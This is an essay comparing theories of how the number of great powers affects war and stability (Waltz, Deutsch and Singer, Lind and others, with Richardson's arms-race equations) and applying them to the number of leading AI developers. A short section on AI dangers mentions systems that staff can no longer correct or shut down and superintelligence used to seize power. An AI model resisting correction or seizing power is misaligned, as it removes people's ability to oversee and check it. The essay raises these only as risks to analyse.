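# Is one, two or many safest? The polarity debate in international relations and the number of leading AI developers

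## Poles, stability and who leads in AI

In international relations, polarity is the number of great powers, or poles, in the world at a given time. A great power is a state in the top rank of capability. A world with one pole is unipolar, a world with two is bipolar, and a world with three or more is multipolar. Many scholars think the number of poles affects how often states fight and how large their wars become, regardless of which states are the great powers or what their leaders believe.

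International relations scholars have never agreed on which number of great powers is best. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in 1964 that the world is most stable with two. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in the same year that stability grows with the number of powers. In 1999, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, William Wohlforth argued that a world with one dominant power is both lasting and peaceful. People who study AI risk now ask a similar question about the companies and governments that build AI, often using the same vocabulary. That vocabulary is only useful if the words have fixed meanings, and in the original debate they often did not.

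### Counting the great powers

In the winter of 2025–26, the American magazine *Foreign Affairs* published two essays disputing the common view that the world has become multipolar. Jennifer Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, counts two great powers, the United States and China, while C. Raja Mohan (2026), in *The Multipolar Delusion*, counts one.

In a longer study for the journal *International Security*, Lind (2024) uses measurement to arrive at a count of two poles. She began with a list of the great powers from 1820 to 1990 on which scholars broadly agree, and looked for measures that would reproduce it, expressing each country's score as a share of the leading state's. Gross domestic product (GDP) worked well, and so did GDP multiplied by GDP per head, which lowers the scores of countries that are large but poor. GDP per head alone failed, because many minor states are rich. She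 then took the middle half of the historical great powers as the normal range, which ran from 17 to 45 percent of the leader's GDP, with a median of 27. The Soviet Union at its peak had about 44 percent of American GDP and still kept the United States in an arms race for decades, so a state can be a pole with a much smaller economy than the leader's.

China easily meets this standard. Lind puts its GDP at 130 percent of the American figure and its score on the combined measure at 36 percent, where the Soviet Union never got above 16. China is weaker than the Soviet Union only in military spending, at 32 percent of the American level against the Soviets' 100. But the Soviets spent as much as 14 percent of their GDP to reach that level, and China spends about two percent. No other country meets both the economic and military thresholds. Germany and Japan meet only the economic one, while India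 and Russia are close to the economic threshold and far below the military one.

Lind's thresholds are only as good as the list of great powers she fitted them to, which records what scholars already thought a great power was. Her range covers the middle half of past great powers and so leaves out the weakest quarter, which means a state that falls slightly below it may still be a great power. Lind adds that a real great power would have defeated Ukraine. This is a different kind of test, and a doubtful one, because the United States lost in Vietnam and was still considered a great power.

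Mohan defines a pole much more strictly, as a state that can project military power across the globe, lead in technology and industry, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks to the whole system. China fails on several of these criteria. Few international transactions use its currency, and its armed forces lack the bases, logistics and allies to operate worldwide. Mohan also cites how states responded when Washington imposed tariffs on nearly every country in April 2025. The European Union gave way with little protest, and Japan and South Korea promised to invest $550 billion and $300 billion in the United States. Only China retaliated, by restricting exports of rare-earth elements, and it got a negotiated truce. That exception complicates Mohan's count of one pole, because Lind counts China as the second.

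Mohan and Lind disagree even about the size of the Chinese economy. Mohan puts it at about two-thirds the size of the American one, and Lind's figure is about twice as high. Both are defensible, because the lower figure is roughly the ratio at market exchange rates and the higher is roughly the ratio at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in China. Market rates are a better measure of what a country can buy abroad, while purchasing power parity is a better measure of how many soldiers and ships it can pay for at home.

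The right standard for counting poles depends on the purpose of the count. The Soviet Union would probably also fail a strict application of Mohan's list, since its currency was not convertible and its economy was less than half the size of the American economy. The Cold War would then have had one pole, and hardly anyone describes it that way. Waltz, Deutsch and Singer were arguing about the danger of war between rivals. For that purpose, it matters whether a second state can sustain a dangerous contest with the first, but not whether it could also run the world's finances. Lind's lower standard therefore fits their question better, while Mohan's fits the question of how freely the strongest state can act.

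Other scholars count the poles differently. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, counts three, with Russia as the third. John Mearsheimer, a well-known theorist of great-power rivalry, dates a "new multipolarity" from 2017, according to the magazine India's World. Emma Ashford, an American foreign-policy scholar, prefers the term "unbalanced multipolarity". Giorgi Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026), in *The Unipolar Delusion*, reply to Mohan directly. They hold that unipolarity has ended and that Washington keeps acting as if it had not. Their main evidence is the war on Iran that began in February 2026. American and Israeli forces did great damage to Iran's defenses, yet Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, oil prices rose, and Russia collected the extra revenue. This is good evidence that military superiority does not guarantee political results, but weaker evidence about the number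 of poles, because strong states have failed to get their way in small wars whether the world had one, two or many poles.

### Durable and peaceful

"Stability" is a more troublesome term than "pole" because it has two senses, and a system can be stable in one but not the other. A system is durable if the number of poles stays the same, and peaceful if the great powers avoid major war. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman 1984) interprets Deutsch and Singer's "stable" as more likely to remain in a steady, peaceful state, which combines both senses.

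The years after the Cold War show why durability and peace need to be considered separately. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Nuno Monteiro (2014) argued that American dominance could last a long time but would involve frequent fighting. Nuclear weapons make a war against the dominant state ruinous, so rising powers have little reason to mount a military challenge, provided the dominant state leaves their economies room to grow. But a small state that defies the dominant power has no rival great power to protect it, and small states that quarrel with each other have no patrons to hold them back. The dominant power can also fight with few losses. In 1991 Iraq had the fifth-largest army in the world, and the United States drove it out of Kuwait with 148 combat deaths. Wars in Serbia, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya followed.

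If only wars between great powers count, a world with one great power is peaceful by definition, since such a war needs at least two. A claim that some number of poles is "peaceful" therefore has to specify which wars it covers. Avoiding great-power war also does not guarantee that a system will last. The two Cold War superpowers never went to war with each other, but the bipolar system ended when one of them collapsed.

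### Poles and blocs

Polarity also differs from alliance polarization, the degree to which states have sorted themselves into opposed blocs. Polarization can be high or low whatever the number of great powers. Rapkin, Thompson and Christopherson (1979), in *Bipolarity and Bipolarization in the Cold War Era*, complained that scholars kept confusing the two concepts, and proposed using "polarity" for the distribution of power and "polarization" for the clustering of states around the strongest ones. Wayman sorted four periods of European history by both, using the terms "power polarity" and "cluster polarity" for much the same things.

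| Period in Europe | Great powers | Alliances |
|---|---|---|
| After the First World War, before Hitler's rise | several | no two fixed camps |
| Second World War | several | two opposed camps |
| Early 1950s | two | two opposed camps |
| Early 1970s | two | camps loosening |

People often forget the second row. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union needed each other against Germany and its allies, so power lay with several states even though nearly every state had picked one of two sides. Calling that world "bipolar" because it had two sides, and then blaming its wars on there being two great powers, is a mistake that more data can't correct. Wayman found that the two kinds of bipolarity were related to war in different ways, at least in the twentieth century. He also used "unipolar" for a system in which no states fear each other, regardless of whether one state is dominant,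 so readers need to check the definitions of even careful authors.

### Who leads in AI

Counting AI developers raises the same problems. A leading AI developer is a company or state project that can train models at or near the most capable level. By analogy, each one is a pole, and the number of poles depends on whether one counts companies or states.

Among companies, three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest publicly available models in December 2026. Other American developers, including Meta, are near that level. The best Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are some months behind and are best known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A strict threshold therefore gives three poles, but there is no settled threshold, and a looser one would give more. Outsiders can also rank only released models, and the leading companies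 have stronger ones that they have not released.

Lind's point about the Soviet Union, that a pole can matter without matching the leader, also applies to AI. A developer some months behind may be close enough to make the leader hurry, or to cause a serious accident of its own. Such gaps may not last nearly as long between companies as between empires.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, written in 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, Adam Segal describes AI as bipolar among states, with the United States and China as the two poles. He notes that the United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025, he adds, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China was second with 15 percent. If we loosely apply Lind's yardstick and divide by the leader's score, China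 had a little over a third as many models as the United States and a fifth of its computing power. Both ratios would fall inside Lind's normal range for a great power's GDP, though nobody has shown that this range means anything for AI.

Tom Tugendhat and Ahlberg also see two poles in *The New Bipolar World of AI*. Their standard is closer to Mohan's. They consider a state sovereign in AI only if it can design, train, run, secure and deploy advanced systems without anyone's permission. Taken literally, this may exclude every state, since China has been trying to get around American limits on chip sales and American companies train on chips made largely in Taiwan. But it does explain why the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states do not count as poles, even though all of them use AI and some hold important parts of the supply chain. Segal thinks they may never catch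 up if advanced models keep needing huge amounts of energy and money and AI starts to speed up its own development.

Whether to count companies or states depends on who is in charge. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge in China. In the United States, the balance between government and private firms is unsettled. Private firms put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, even as American forces were using its Claude model in operations against Iran. If Washington can direct American firms, they behave as one pole in a contest with China; otherwise they are several poles that compete with each other as well as with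 the Chinese.

### What "safest" has to cover

Waltz and his opponents worried mostly about war, but for AI, war is one of three dangers. A state might attack a rival while it still can because it fears the rival will soon have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

Another danger is accident or loss of control. A developer might release a system that does great harm nobody intended, or build one that its own staff can no longer correct or shut down. The old debate has no close equivalent, because scholars assumed that governments control their own weapons. Racing, which means developing faster than one would choose if no rival could get ahead, affects this danger more than the others.

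The remaining danger is power concentration, in which so few people control advanced AI that others cannot check them. Segal warns that a company with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI better than people in every field, could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. The older literature helps a little here, because Monteiro and Mohan both wrote about what a state does when no other state can stop it.

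The question is how many leading AI developers, or states with such developers, would minimize these three dangers taken together. Some people answer one. A single developer far enough ahead has no need to race and can use its lead to work on safety, but it may also gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals combined, and everyone else then depends on its good behavior. Others answer two, usually meaning the United States and China, because they think each can deter the other and two parties can reach and police an agreement more easily than many can. Still others favor several, so that no company or government can dictate to the rest, and they accept that more competitors may mean more pressure to cut corners.

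## Waltz's case that two great powers are safest

Kenneth Waltz first made the case for two great powers in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, published in the journal *Daedalus* in 1964. He argued that the two superpowers were safer than the five or so powers of nineteenth-century Europe, which had kept a rough balance by changing alliances. The Cuban missile crisis had happened less than two years earlier, and many scholars thought two hostile superpowers made the world unusually dangerous. Some were nostalgic for the older European system.

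Waltz defined stability as both a system's durability and the "peacefulness of adjustment within it" (quoted in Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*). His arguments for bipolarity mostly concern peacefulness. The record on durability is against him, since Europe had several great powers for about three centuries and the bipolar world lasted less than fifty years.

Waltz later built the argument into a general theory, neorealism, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and summarized it in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). The theory starts from anarchy, which here means that no authority above the states holds a monopoly of legitimate force, so each state has to look after its own safety. When one arms to defend itself, its neighbors cannot be sure of its purpose and arm too, and all of them may end up less safe even if none wants a war. Scholars call this the security dilemma.

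Anarchy is constant, so it can explain why wars keep happening but not why some periods have more of them. Waltz explained that difference by the number of great powers. He compared states to firms in a market, where an economist who knows the number of firms can predict a good deal about their behavior without knowing who runs them. He thought any particular war depended on the people and circumstances involved, and he did not claim to explain it.

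### Four reasons from the Cold War

Waltz gave four reasons in his 1964 essay, all based on observing the United States and the Soviet Union. One is that a world with two powers has no peripheries. Only two states can act across the globe, and anything that happens anywhere may help one and hurt the other, so neither can ignore it. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could dismiss the crisis over Czechoslovakia as a quarrel in a faraway country between people the British knew nothing about. Waltz wrote that President Truman could not say that about the Koreans in 1950, and that the Americans "had to know about them or quickly find out."

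Competition also spreads into many fields besides territory and arms. The superpowers compared growth rates, rockets and reputations. Waltz noted that Richard Nixon, as vice president, had praised the Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation as a victory in the Cold War. He thought this breadth made the rivalry more stable, because a state that worries about small losses in every field will respond before they become large.

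His third reason is that two great powers face constant pressure and recurrent crises. He counted this in favor of a two-power world because a crisis happens only when one state tries to change something and another resists, and he worried more about changes that nobody resisted. In the late 1940s somebody always resisted. Communist guerrillas fought in Greece, and Truman promised aid to governments under such threats. Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and Washington answered with the Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance. When the Western powers planned a West German state, the Soviets blockaded Berlin.

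If each crisis carried even a 2 percent chance of a major war, twenty crises would together carry a chance of about one in three. Waltz's claim therefore holds only if early resistance prevents something worse, as resistance to Hitler in 1936 might have done.

Waltz's last reason is that the superpowers were so much stronger than every other state that each could lose an ally without endangering its own security. China, the most populous country in the world, joined the Soviet side in 1949 and broke with it around 1960, and neither change upset the balance between Washington and Moscow.

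This last point is hard to reconcile with the claim that there are no peripheries. If a superpower can lose China and carry on, it is not clear why it should care so much about Korea. Christensen and Snyder (1990) address a version of this problem in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, a study of alliances before the two world wars. They argue that a superpower should help a distant ally only in proportion to the power at stake, which will usually be small. Cold War leaders often did much more, which Christensen and Snyder attribute mainly to domestic politics and mistaken perceptions.

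Their answer makes Waltz's logic consistent but weakens his case. He counted prompt resistance everywhere among the benefits of having two powers. If having two powers explains only limited involvement, much of that resistance had other causes, and another pair of superpowers might not resist in the same way. This objection is weaker for Western Europe and Japan, whose industry was large enough to affect the balance of power.

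### Balancing at home and through allies

The 1979 book gives a more general reason why two powers should manage their rivalry better. States balance against a rival, or offset its strength, internally by building up their own economies and armed forces, and externally by finding allies or drawing away the rival's. Two superpowers have no third state of their own rank to recruit, so they mostly have to balance internally.

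Waltz thought internal balancing more reliable than alliances because a government controls its own factories and soldiers, while an ally may change its mind. Internal balancing is also easier to judge, because a state only has to compare its own strength with one rival's, rather than guess who will join which side, how hard they will fight and whether they will stay. Waltz (2000) repeated that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows, and that the cohesion of coalitions is hard to estimate.

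The number of possible alignments rises quickly with the number of powers. Two powers can oppose each other in only one way, but five can split into two opposing camps in fifteen ways if everyone takes a side, and in ninety if some may stay neutral. Many of these combinations are implausible at any given moment, but others that looked implausible have happened. Few people in the mid-1930s expected the pact that Hitler and Stalin made in 1939.

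Waltz argued that the flexible alliances of the old European balance, which its admirers liked, limited each state's choice of strategy. Any power could in principle ally with any other, so a state that might lose its partner had to keep that partner happy and avoid putting off possible future ones. In a two-power world, the lesser states have no better ally to turn to, so alliances are rigid and the leaders are free to choose their own strategy.

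Waltz also expected two great powers to depend on each other less. Great powers tend to be larger when there are fewer of them, and a continent-sized state can supply more of its own needs than Britain, France or Germany could in their heyday. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little with each other, so they had fewer occasions for dispute. This part of the argument has aged worst. China and the United States are both continental in size, yet their economies are closely linked, and China's limits on rare-earth exports in 2025 were effective because American industry needed the materials. The superpowers' low interdependence was partly a result of Soviet economic policy, which another pair of powers need not share.

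### Overreaction and miscalculation

Waltz thought the typical fault of a bipolar world was overreaction. When each power treats the other's gain as its own loss, both are likely to buy weapons they do not need and fight over places of little value. He thought the typical fault of a multipolar world was miscalculation, because dangers are spread out, nobody is sure whose job it is to deal with them, and an ambitious government can persuade itself that its opponents will not unite. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, and Hitler both hoped their opponents would stay divided.

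Waltz thought miscalculation was worse than overreaction. Miscalculation lets events build until they threaten the whole order and the great powers go to war, while overreaction at worst costs money and perhaps leads to some limited wars. He also thought two powers would correct their own mistakes, because each can see that the other will respond to a reckless move. As evidence, he cited the caution of the United States and the Soviet Union in every crucial case, despite their isolationist traditions and reputations for impulsive behavior.

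The ranking is plausible if the only question is how to avoid another world war. The First and Second World Wars killed far more people than all the wars of the Cold War. But the Cold War's wars were "limited" only in their stakes for the superpowers. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed several million people, most of them Koreans and Vietnamese, and a fair comparison has to include those deaths.

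Two powers can also miscalculate. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson left South Korea outside the line he said the United States would defend. Stalin approved the North Korean invasion that spring, and the Americans then fought for three years. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev misjudged how John Kennedy would react to Soviet missiles in Cuba, and some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites at once. If Kennedy had agreed, an overreaction to a miscalculation might have started the major war that Waltz thought two powers would avoid.

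Waltz can correctly reply that both mistakes came to light quickly and that neither led to a general war. But this makes his claim more modest, because it concedes that two powers also misjudge each other and holds only that they find out sooner. How much of the caution came from there being two powers rather than from their nuclear weapons is a separate dispute, which belongs with the history of wars.

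### How many powers fail: 1914 and the 1930s

Waltz's evidence against a world of many great powers comes largely from the two world wars, which began in opposite ways. In 1914 the great powers rushed into a war over a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. In the 1930s they held back while Germany grew stronger. Christensen and Snyder named the first failure chain-ganging and the second buck-passing.

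Chain-ganging is named after prisoners shackled together, who all go over the edge when one stumbles. It happens when allies are roughly equal and each thinks it cannot survive the other's defeat. On Waltz's account, Germany had to back Austria-Hungary because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in central Europe. Russia likewise had to back France. The weaker or more reckless partner could therefore commit the others, and none of them could control it.

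Waltz compared this with the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France attacked Egypt and expected their American ally to accept the attack, much as Austria-Hungary had expected of Germany. The United States openly opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, and both allies withdrew. The United States could do this because Britain and France needed the alliance far more than it did.

Buck-passing means leaving other states to stop an aggressor. When German troops marched into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would wear each other out. Stalin hoped that Germany and the West would do the same, and said in March 1939 that he would not pull other people's chestnuts out of the fire.

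Neither failure should occur with two superpowers. They do not need their small allies enough to follow them into war, and no small ally could take on the other superpower alone.

Christensen and Snyder accepted all this but objected that a theory under which states in a multipolar world may do far too much or far too little cannot predict which they will do. To make it predictive, they added an idea from Robert Jervis, an American scholar of the security dilemma, that it matters whether attacking or defending is easier. If attacking is easier, an ally may fall within weeks, so its partners must fight at full strength from the first day. If defending is easier, the ally can hold out for a while, so its partners can wait and join the war after the fighting has weakened the other states.

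Before both world wars, generals and politicians were almost exactly wrong about whether attack or defense had the advantage. Before 1914 they remembered short, decisive wars and expected another, although railways and firepower favored the defender. In the 1930s they expected another stalemate like the trenches, although tanks and aircraft had made attack easier. Christensen and Snyder therefore argued that beliefs about offense and defense determine which failure occurs. They also suggested that soldiers prefer offensive plans when civilians don't control them, and that civilians had more control over armies in the 1930s.

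Russia is their best case, because it faced a similar choice twice. In 1910 its General Staff saw no need for a hurried offensive to help France. Within a few years Russian planners feared that Germany would crush France quickly and then turn on them. In August 1914 they invaded East Prussia before their army was ready, and lost about 100,000 men at Tannenberg. In 1939 Germany was again likely to attack France first. Stalin thought France could hold out alone, so he made a deal with Hitler and waited. Khrushchev recalled how shocked Stalin was when France collapsed in 1940.

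The French case is less clear-cut. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, Hitler would have needed most of his army to defeat Czechoslovakia, and France would have had an advantage of about seven to one in the west. Germany's western fortifications had 517 bunkers then and 11,283 a year later. Yet France did not fight in 1938 and declared war in 1939, when its prospects were much worse. Christensen and Snyder attribute this to Britain, which offered no help over Czechoslovakia but promised to support Poland.

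They also found that General Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that an attack on Germany would be a bloody repeat of the Somme, but told Chamberlain that same September that a joint attack would surely succeed. Gamelin seems to have adjusted his view of defense to suit a policy of waiting for the British. If so, beliefs about offense and defense were partly an excuse for buck-passing and explain less than Christensen and Snyder's theory requires.

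Waltz's account of 1914 has a more serious problem. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (Dominic Tierney, *International Studies Quarterly*, 2011) argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that the First World War is not an example of it. Some of Christensen and Snyder's own evidence supports this. In the Balkan crisis of 1912, France was at least as eager to stand up for Russia's interests as Russia was, and the French war minister scolded the Russian military attaché for his government's weak response to Austria. Russian officials believed that Germany was restraining Austria, and no general war followed. In 1914 Europe had the same great powers and much the same alliances, but Germany encouraged Austria instead. If Germany could choose between restraining and encouraging Austria, the alliance did not force it into war.

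This leaves buck-passing as the stronger half of Waltz's case against many powers, but having many powers is not enough to cause it. Christensen and Snyder mention the 1880s, when Europe had several great powers and avoided both chain-ganging and buck-passing. This may be because each power looked too well defended to conquer, though they allow that Otto von Bismarck's limited aims and diplomatic skill may also explain it.

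### Two powers, or two giants

Much of Waltz's argument depends on each superpower knowing that if it does not resist the other, nobody will. He attributes this to there being two powers, but it combines two claims. The number of powers gives reasonable support to the claim that each superpower knows who its main rival is. The claim that neither can leave resistance to someone else depends on how much stronger the two are than all other states.

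If there were three great powers, each far stronger than any state outside the three, none would need small allies, but each could hope that the other two would fight and exhaust themselves, as Stalin hoped in 1939. With three great powers, then, buck-passing remains possible even when the gap between them and other states is wide. If instead there were two leading states with several strong ones not far behind, each leader would know its rival but could reasonably expect the other strong states to do some of the resisting. Something like this may be true today. Japan is not a pole on Lind's count, yet American governments have pressed it for years to spend more on its own defense.

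The gap also determines whether a leader can restrain its allies. Wayman's example was the war between Athens and Sparta, which began in 431 BC. Athens could not let Corinth capture the navy of Corcyra, a friendly island state, and Sparta could not do without Corinth's wealth. Leaders on both sides tried to settle the quarrel by arbitration, but their allies drew them into war. Wayman classed the Greek world of that time as multipolar because each city relied on its coalition to survive, though people often call it bipolar because it had two leading cities.

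Wayman calls power bipolar only when two hostile states are strong enough, compared with the rest, to defend themselves without help. This supports Waltz only because the leaders of a bipolar world can then do without their allies by definition. The finding that such leaders can hold their allies back is therefore mostly about inequality of power. Waltz's own explanation of Suez is also about inequality, and would work just as well for a single dominant power.

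Wagner (1993), in *What was bipolarity?*, doubts that even the gap was what mattered. He argues that the Cold War was distinctive because the Soviet Union held a nearly dominant position on the Eurasian continent in peacetime. This would also explain why responsibility was so clear, since only the United States was strong enough to offset that position. If Wagner is right, Waltz was describing what happens when one state nearly dominates a continent and a single outsider can stop it. Two equally strong powers in different geographic positions might find it much harder to tell whose job it was to resist.

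## Deutsch and Singer's case that many great powers are safest

Deutsch and Singer (1964) made the opposing case in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, published in *World Politics* that April. They argued that as the world moves from two great powers toward several, "the frequency and intensity of war should be expected to diminish." Historians of diplomacy had long believed something similar about the European balance of power, and Deutsch and Singer tried to explain why it should be true.

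Deutsch studied how governments take in and use information, and Singer was collecting data on past wars, but their argument rested on reasoning rather than on that data. Haas (1970), in *International Subsystems*, a statistical study of wars, complained that such hypotheses had still received little testing. Cusack (2020), in *Karl Deutsch and Realist Theory in International Politics*, counts Deutsch and Singer's paper among the most systematic critiques of mainstream realism, which treats world politics as a struggle for power among states.

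Deutsch and Singer defined a system's stability as the probability that it keeps its essential characteristics, that no single nation becomes dominant, that most members survive, and that large-scale war does not occur. For a single state, stability meant the probability of staying independent and intact without much risk of having to fight a "war for survival".

This definition, like Waltz's, combines durability with peacefulness. Because it requires that no single power dominate, a world with one dominant power is unstable by definition, however peaceful it is. The paper therefore can't settle whether a single power would keep the peace.

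### More pairs, more ties

Deutsch and Singer called one of their two arguments "interaction opportunity". Among n great powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. Each pair can trade, bargain and quarrel on its own terms. With only one pair, every dispute is between the same two powers, and each comes to see the other as its permanent enemy. With ten pairs, a state's opponent on one issue may be its partner on another, which gives both a reason to limit their quarrel.

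Ralf Dahrendorf, a German sociologist whom Deutsch and Singer cited, similarly argued that conflict within a society grows more intense when its divisions all fall along the same line. People who vote differently but attend the same church have more reason to stay on good terms than people divided by both politics and religion.

Germany had ties of this kind in the 1880s. It was allied with Austria-Hungary and, from 1887, had a secret treaty with Russia, Austria-Hungary's rival in the Balkans, so it had reason to restrain both. In 1890 Germany let the Russian treaty lapse, and by 1894 Russia had allied with France. Europe still had the same great powers, and so the same number of pairs, but it had lost a tie that cut across its most dangerous rivalry. Having several powers makes such ties possible but does not guarantee them.

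For this reason Wayman attributes the benefit to loose alliances rather than to the number of great powers. Deutsch and Singer partly anticipated this by writing about "independent" actors, since a power tied tightly to a bloc is not fully independent. But if independence is what makes the system safer, the practical advice is to keep alliances loose, which is also possible with two great powers, as in Europe in the early 1970s.

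Wayman also distinguishes cross-cutting ties from the work of intermediaries, which are states on moderately good terms with both sides of a dispute. In 1968 France offered Paris as a meeting place that both the United States and North Vietnam could accept. Intermediaries can also make proposals that neither side would accept from its enemy. But they need not be great powers. Austria and Switzerland hosted summits between the American and Soviet leaders, so the bipolar world had intermediaries too.

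Cross-cutting ties can also make matters worse. A state under threat on one issue may stir up conflict on another, splitting its opponents by uniting some of them against a shared enemy. Wayman gives the example of the Soviet Union, which wanted influence in Arab countries where Soviet communism was unpopular and won favor with militant Arabs by arming them against Israel. Saudi Arabia's monarchy, under threat from Arab radicals, could similarly protect itself by leading the financing of the struggle against Israel.

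### Divided attention

Deutsch and Singer's other argument is based on governments' limited attention. If one of n powers divides its attention evenly among its rivals, each rival receives 1/(n − 1) of it. That share is 100 percent with two powers, 50 percent with three, 33 percent with four and 25 percent with five. It falls most when a third power is added, and less with each further power.

They then supposed that a state must give a rival some minimum percentage of its attention before it starts to act in ways that lead toward armed conflict. If extra powers push the share below that minimum, quarrels should fail to escalate. This would take at least five powers if the minimum is 30 percent, and at least seven if it is 20 percent. There is no obvious way to measure the minimum, and it probably varies with the quarrel, because a state can ignore a tariff dispute more easily than an army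 on its border.

Bordachev's *In Chase of Vanishing Poles* (2024), a critical history of the concept of polarity, quotes a later version of the argument by the political scientist Patrick James. James adds that hostility is less likely to build up across the whole system when conflicts are sporadic and involve different sets of states. This also assumes that old quarrels fade while governments deal with new ones.

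The assumption that states divide their attention evenly is the weakest part of the argument. In 1889 Britain adopted a rule that its navy should match the next two largest combined, then mainly those of France and Russia. It settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and by 1912 it was measuring its fleet against Germany's alone. Europe still had several great powers, but Britain now gave most of its naval attention to one. Cross-cutting ties and divided attention can therefore work against each other, because a state that makes friends with some of its rivals has more attention to spare for the rest.

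More powers also create more pairs that might go to war, so the total risk falls only if the smaller share of attention outweighs the extra pairs. For a rough calculation, set the risk of war in a two-power world at 1, and suppose that the risk within each pair falls in proportion to attention. Five powers form ten pairs, and each power gives a quarter of its attention to each of the others. If one attentive power is enough to start a war, each pair has a quarter of the original risk, and the total rises to 2.5. If a war requires both powers to be attentive, each pair has a sixteenth of the original risk (a quarter times a quarter), and the total falls to about 0.63.

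| Great powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total risk if one attentive power is enough | Total risk if both must be attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 33% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

Deutsch and Singer's case is therefore stronger for wars that grow out of mutual escalation than for wars that one government plans. Even for mutual escalation, adding powers beyond the third makes war only modestly less likely. The calculation also leaves out their minimum level of attention, below which the risk would fall to almost nothing.

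### A check against Richardson's equations

Deutsch and Singer applied the attention argument to arms races, using the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who also wrote equations for the causes of war. They thought powers with divided attention would be less likely to enter the escalating races Richardson described.

For two rival states with arms x₁ and x₂, Richardson's equation for the first state is:

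dx₁/dt = k·x₂ − a·x₁ + g

The left side is the rate at which the state's arms grow. On the right, k measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms, a measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g is a constant for standing grievances. The second state has a matching equation. If both states have the same k and a, and g is zero for both, the race accelerates if k is larger than a and dies out if a is larger than k.

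Anyone can test the attention argument by extending this to n powers. Leave out grievances for now, and let each power divide its reaction evenly among its rivals, so that it reacts to each with strength k/(n − 1):

dxᵢ/dt = [k/(n − 1)] × (the sum of all rivals' arms) − a·xᵢ

If every power has the same amount of arms, x, each faces n − 1 rivals with total arms of (n − 1)x. Multiplying by k/(n − 1) gives kx, so each power's arms change at the rate (k − a)x, however many powers there are.

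Suppose k is 0.12 a year and a is 0.10. Arms then grow by 2 percent a year whether the world has two powers or five. If one power suddenly adds 100 units of arms, a single rival would add 12 units in response in the first year, while four rivals would add 3 each, for the same total. Divided attention weakens each rival's reaction, but more rivals react, and the two effects cancel.

The result holds even if powers divide their attention unevenly. A power could give 70 percent of its reaction to one rival and split the rest, and the general race would still grow at k − a in the long run, as long as each power's reactions add up to k. Arms would grow faster, by 38 percent a year, if attention were not divided and each of five powers reacted to every rival with the full strength of 0.12.

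Divided attention also makes rivals slower to match a state that pulls ahead, which is a disadvantage if that state is planning an attack. In the equations, the gap between any two powers closes at the rate a + k/(n − 1), which is 22 percent a year with two powers and 13 percent with five.

More powers slow the general race only if each power's total reaction falls. Deutsch and Singer's minimum would achieve this. If no power reacted to a rival that received less than 30 percent of its attention, adding a fifth power would stop the race, and arms would shrink by 10 percent a year. Total reaction would also fall if powers spent some of their attention on states they did not fear. The British example suggests that powers may instead turn the spare attention on the rival that remains. Evidence about AI developers is needed to tell whether they do the same.

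Cross-cutting ties could help by lowering the grievance constant, g, which Richardson allowed to be negative when goodwill outweighs complaint. With k and a as before and g at −1, each power's arms change by 0.02x − 1 a year. They fall if each power has fewer than 50 units and rise if each has more. The same amount of goodwill could therefore stop a race that has barely begun but not one between heavily armed powers. At least in this model, interaction opportunity does more to prevent arms races than divided attention does.

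Fear of alliances could make an arms race among more powers worse. *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race* (Hunter, 1980) found that if three nations all compete with each other, arms grow without limit, because each fears that the other two will combine against it. In the equations above, this is like each nation reacting to its rivals' total arms without dividing its attention among them, which would raise growth from 2 percent to 14 percent. When Hunter put two nations in an alliance against the third, arms rose at first only until the weaker side came close to parity.

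Richardson's model leaves out geography, technology and the possibility that a state arms in order to attack, and an extended version fitted the Ethiopian–Eritrean war of 1998–2000 badly. It is still a fair test of Deutsch and Singer's argument, because they used Richardson's kind of arms race to support it. Richardson applied his equations to the years before 1914 by adding up the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and of Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. So his best-known arms race took place among several great powers that had already formed two blocs.

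### The long run and the bomb

Deutsch and Singer concluded that a system of many great powers run on balance-of-power principles eventually destroys itself, though they thought a tight bipolar system was substantially less stable in both the short and the long run. As evidence that such systems shrink, they cited the historian Arnold Toynbee's account of Italy, where the number of city-states fell from 70 or 80 to ten between 1300 and 1527.

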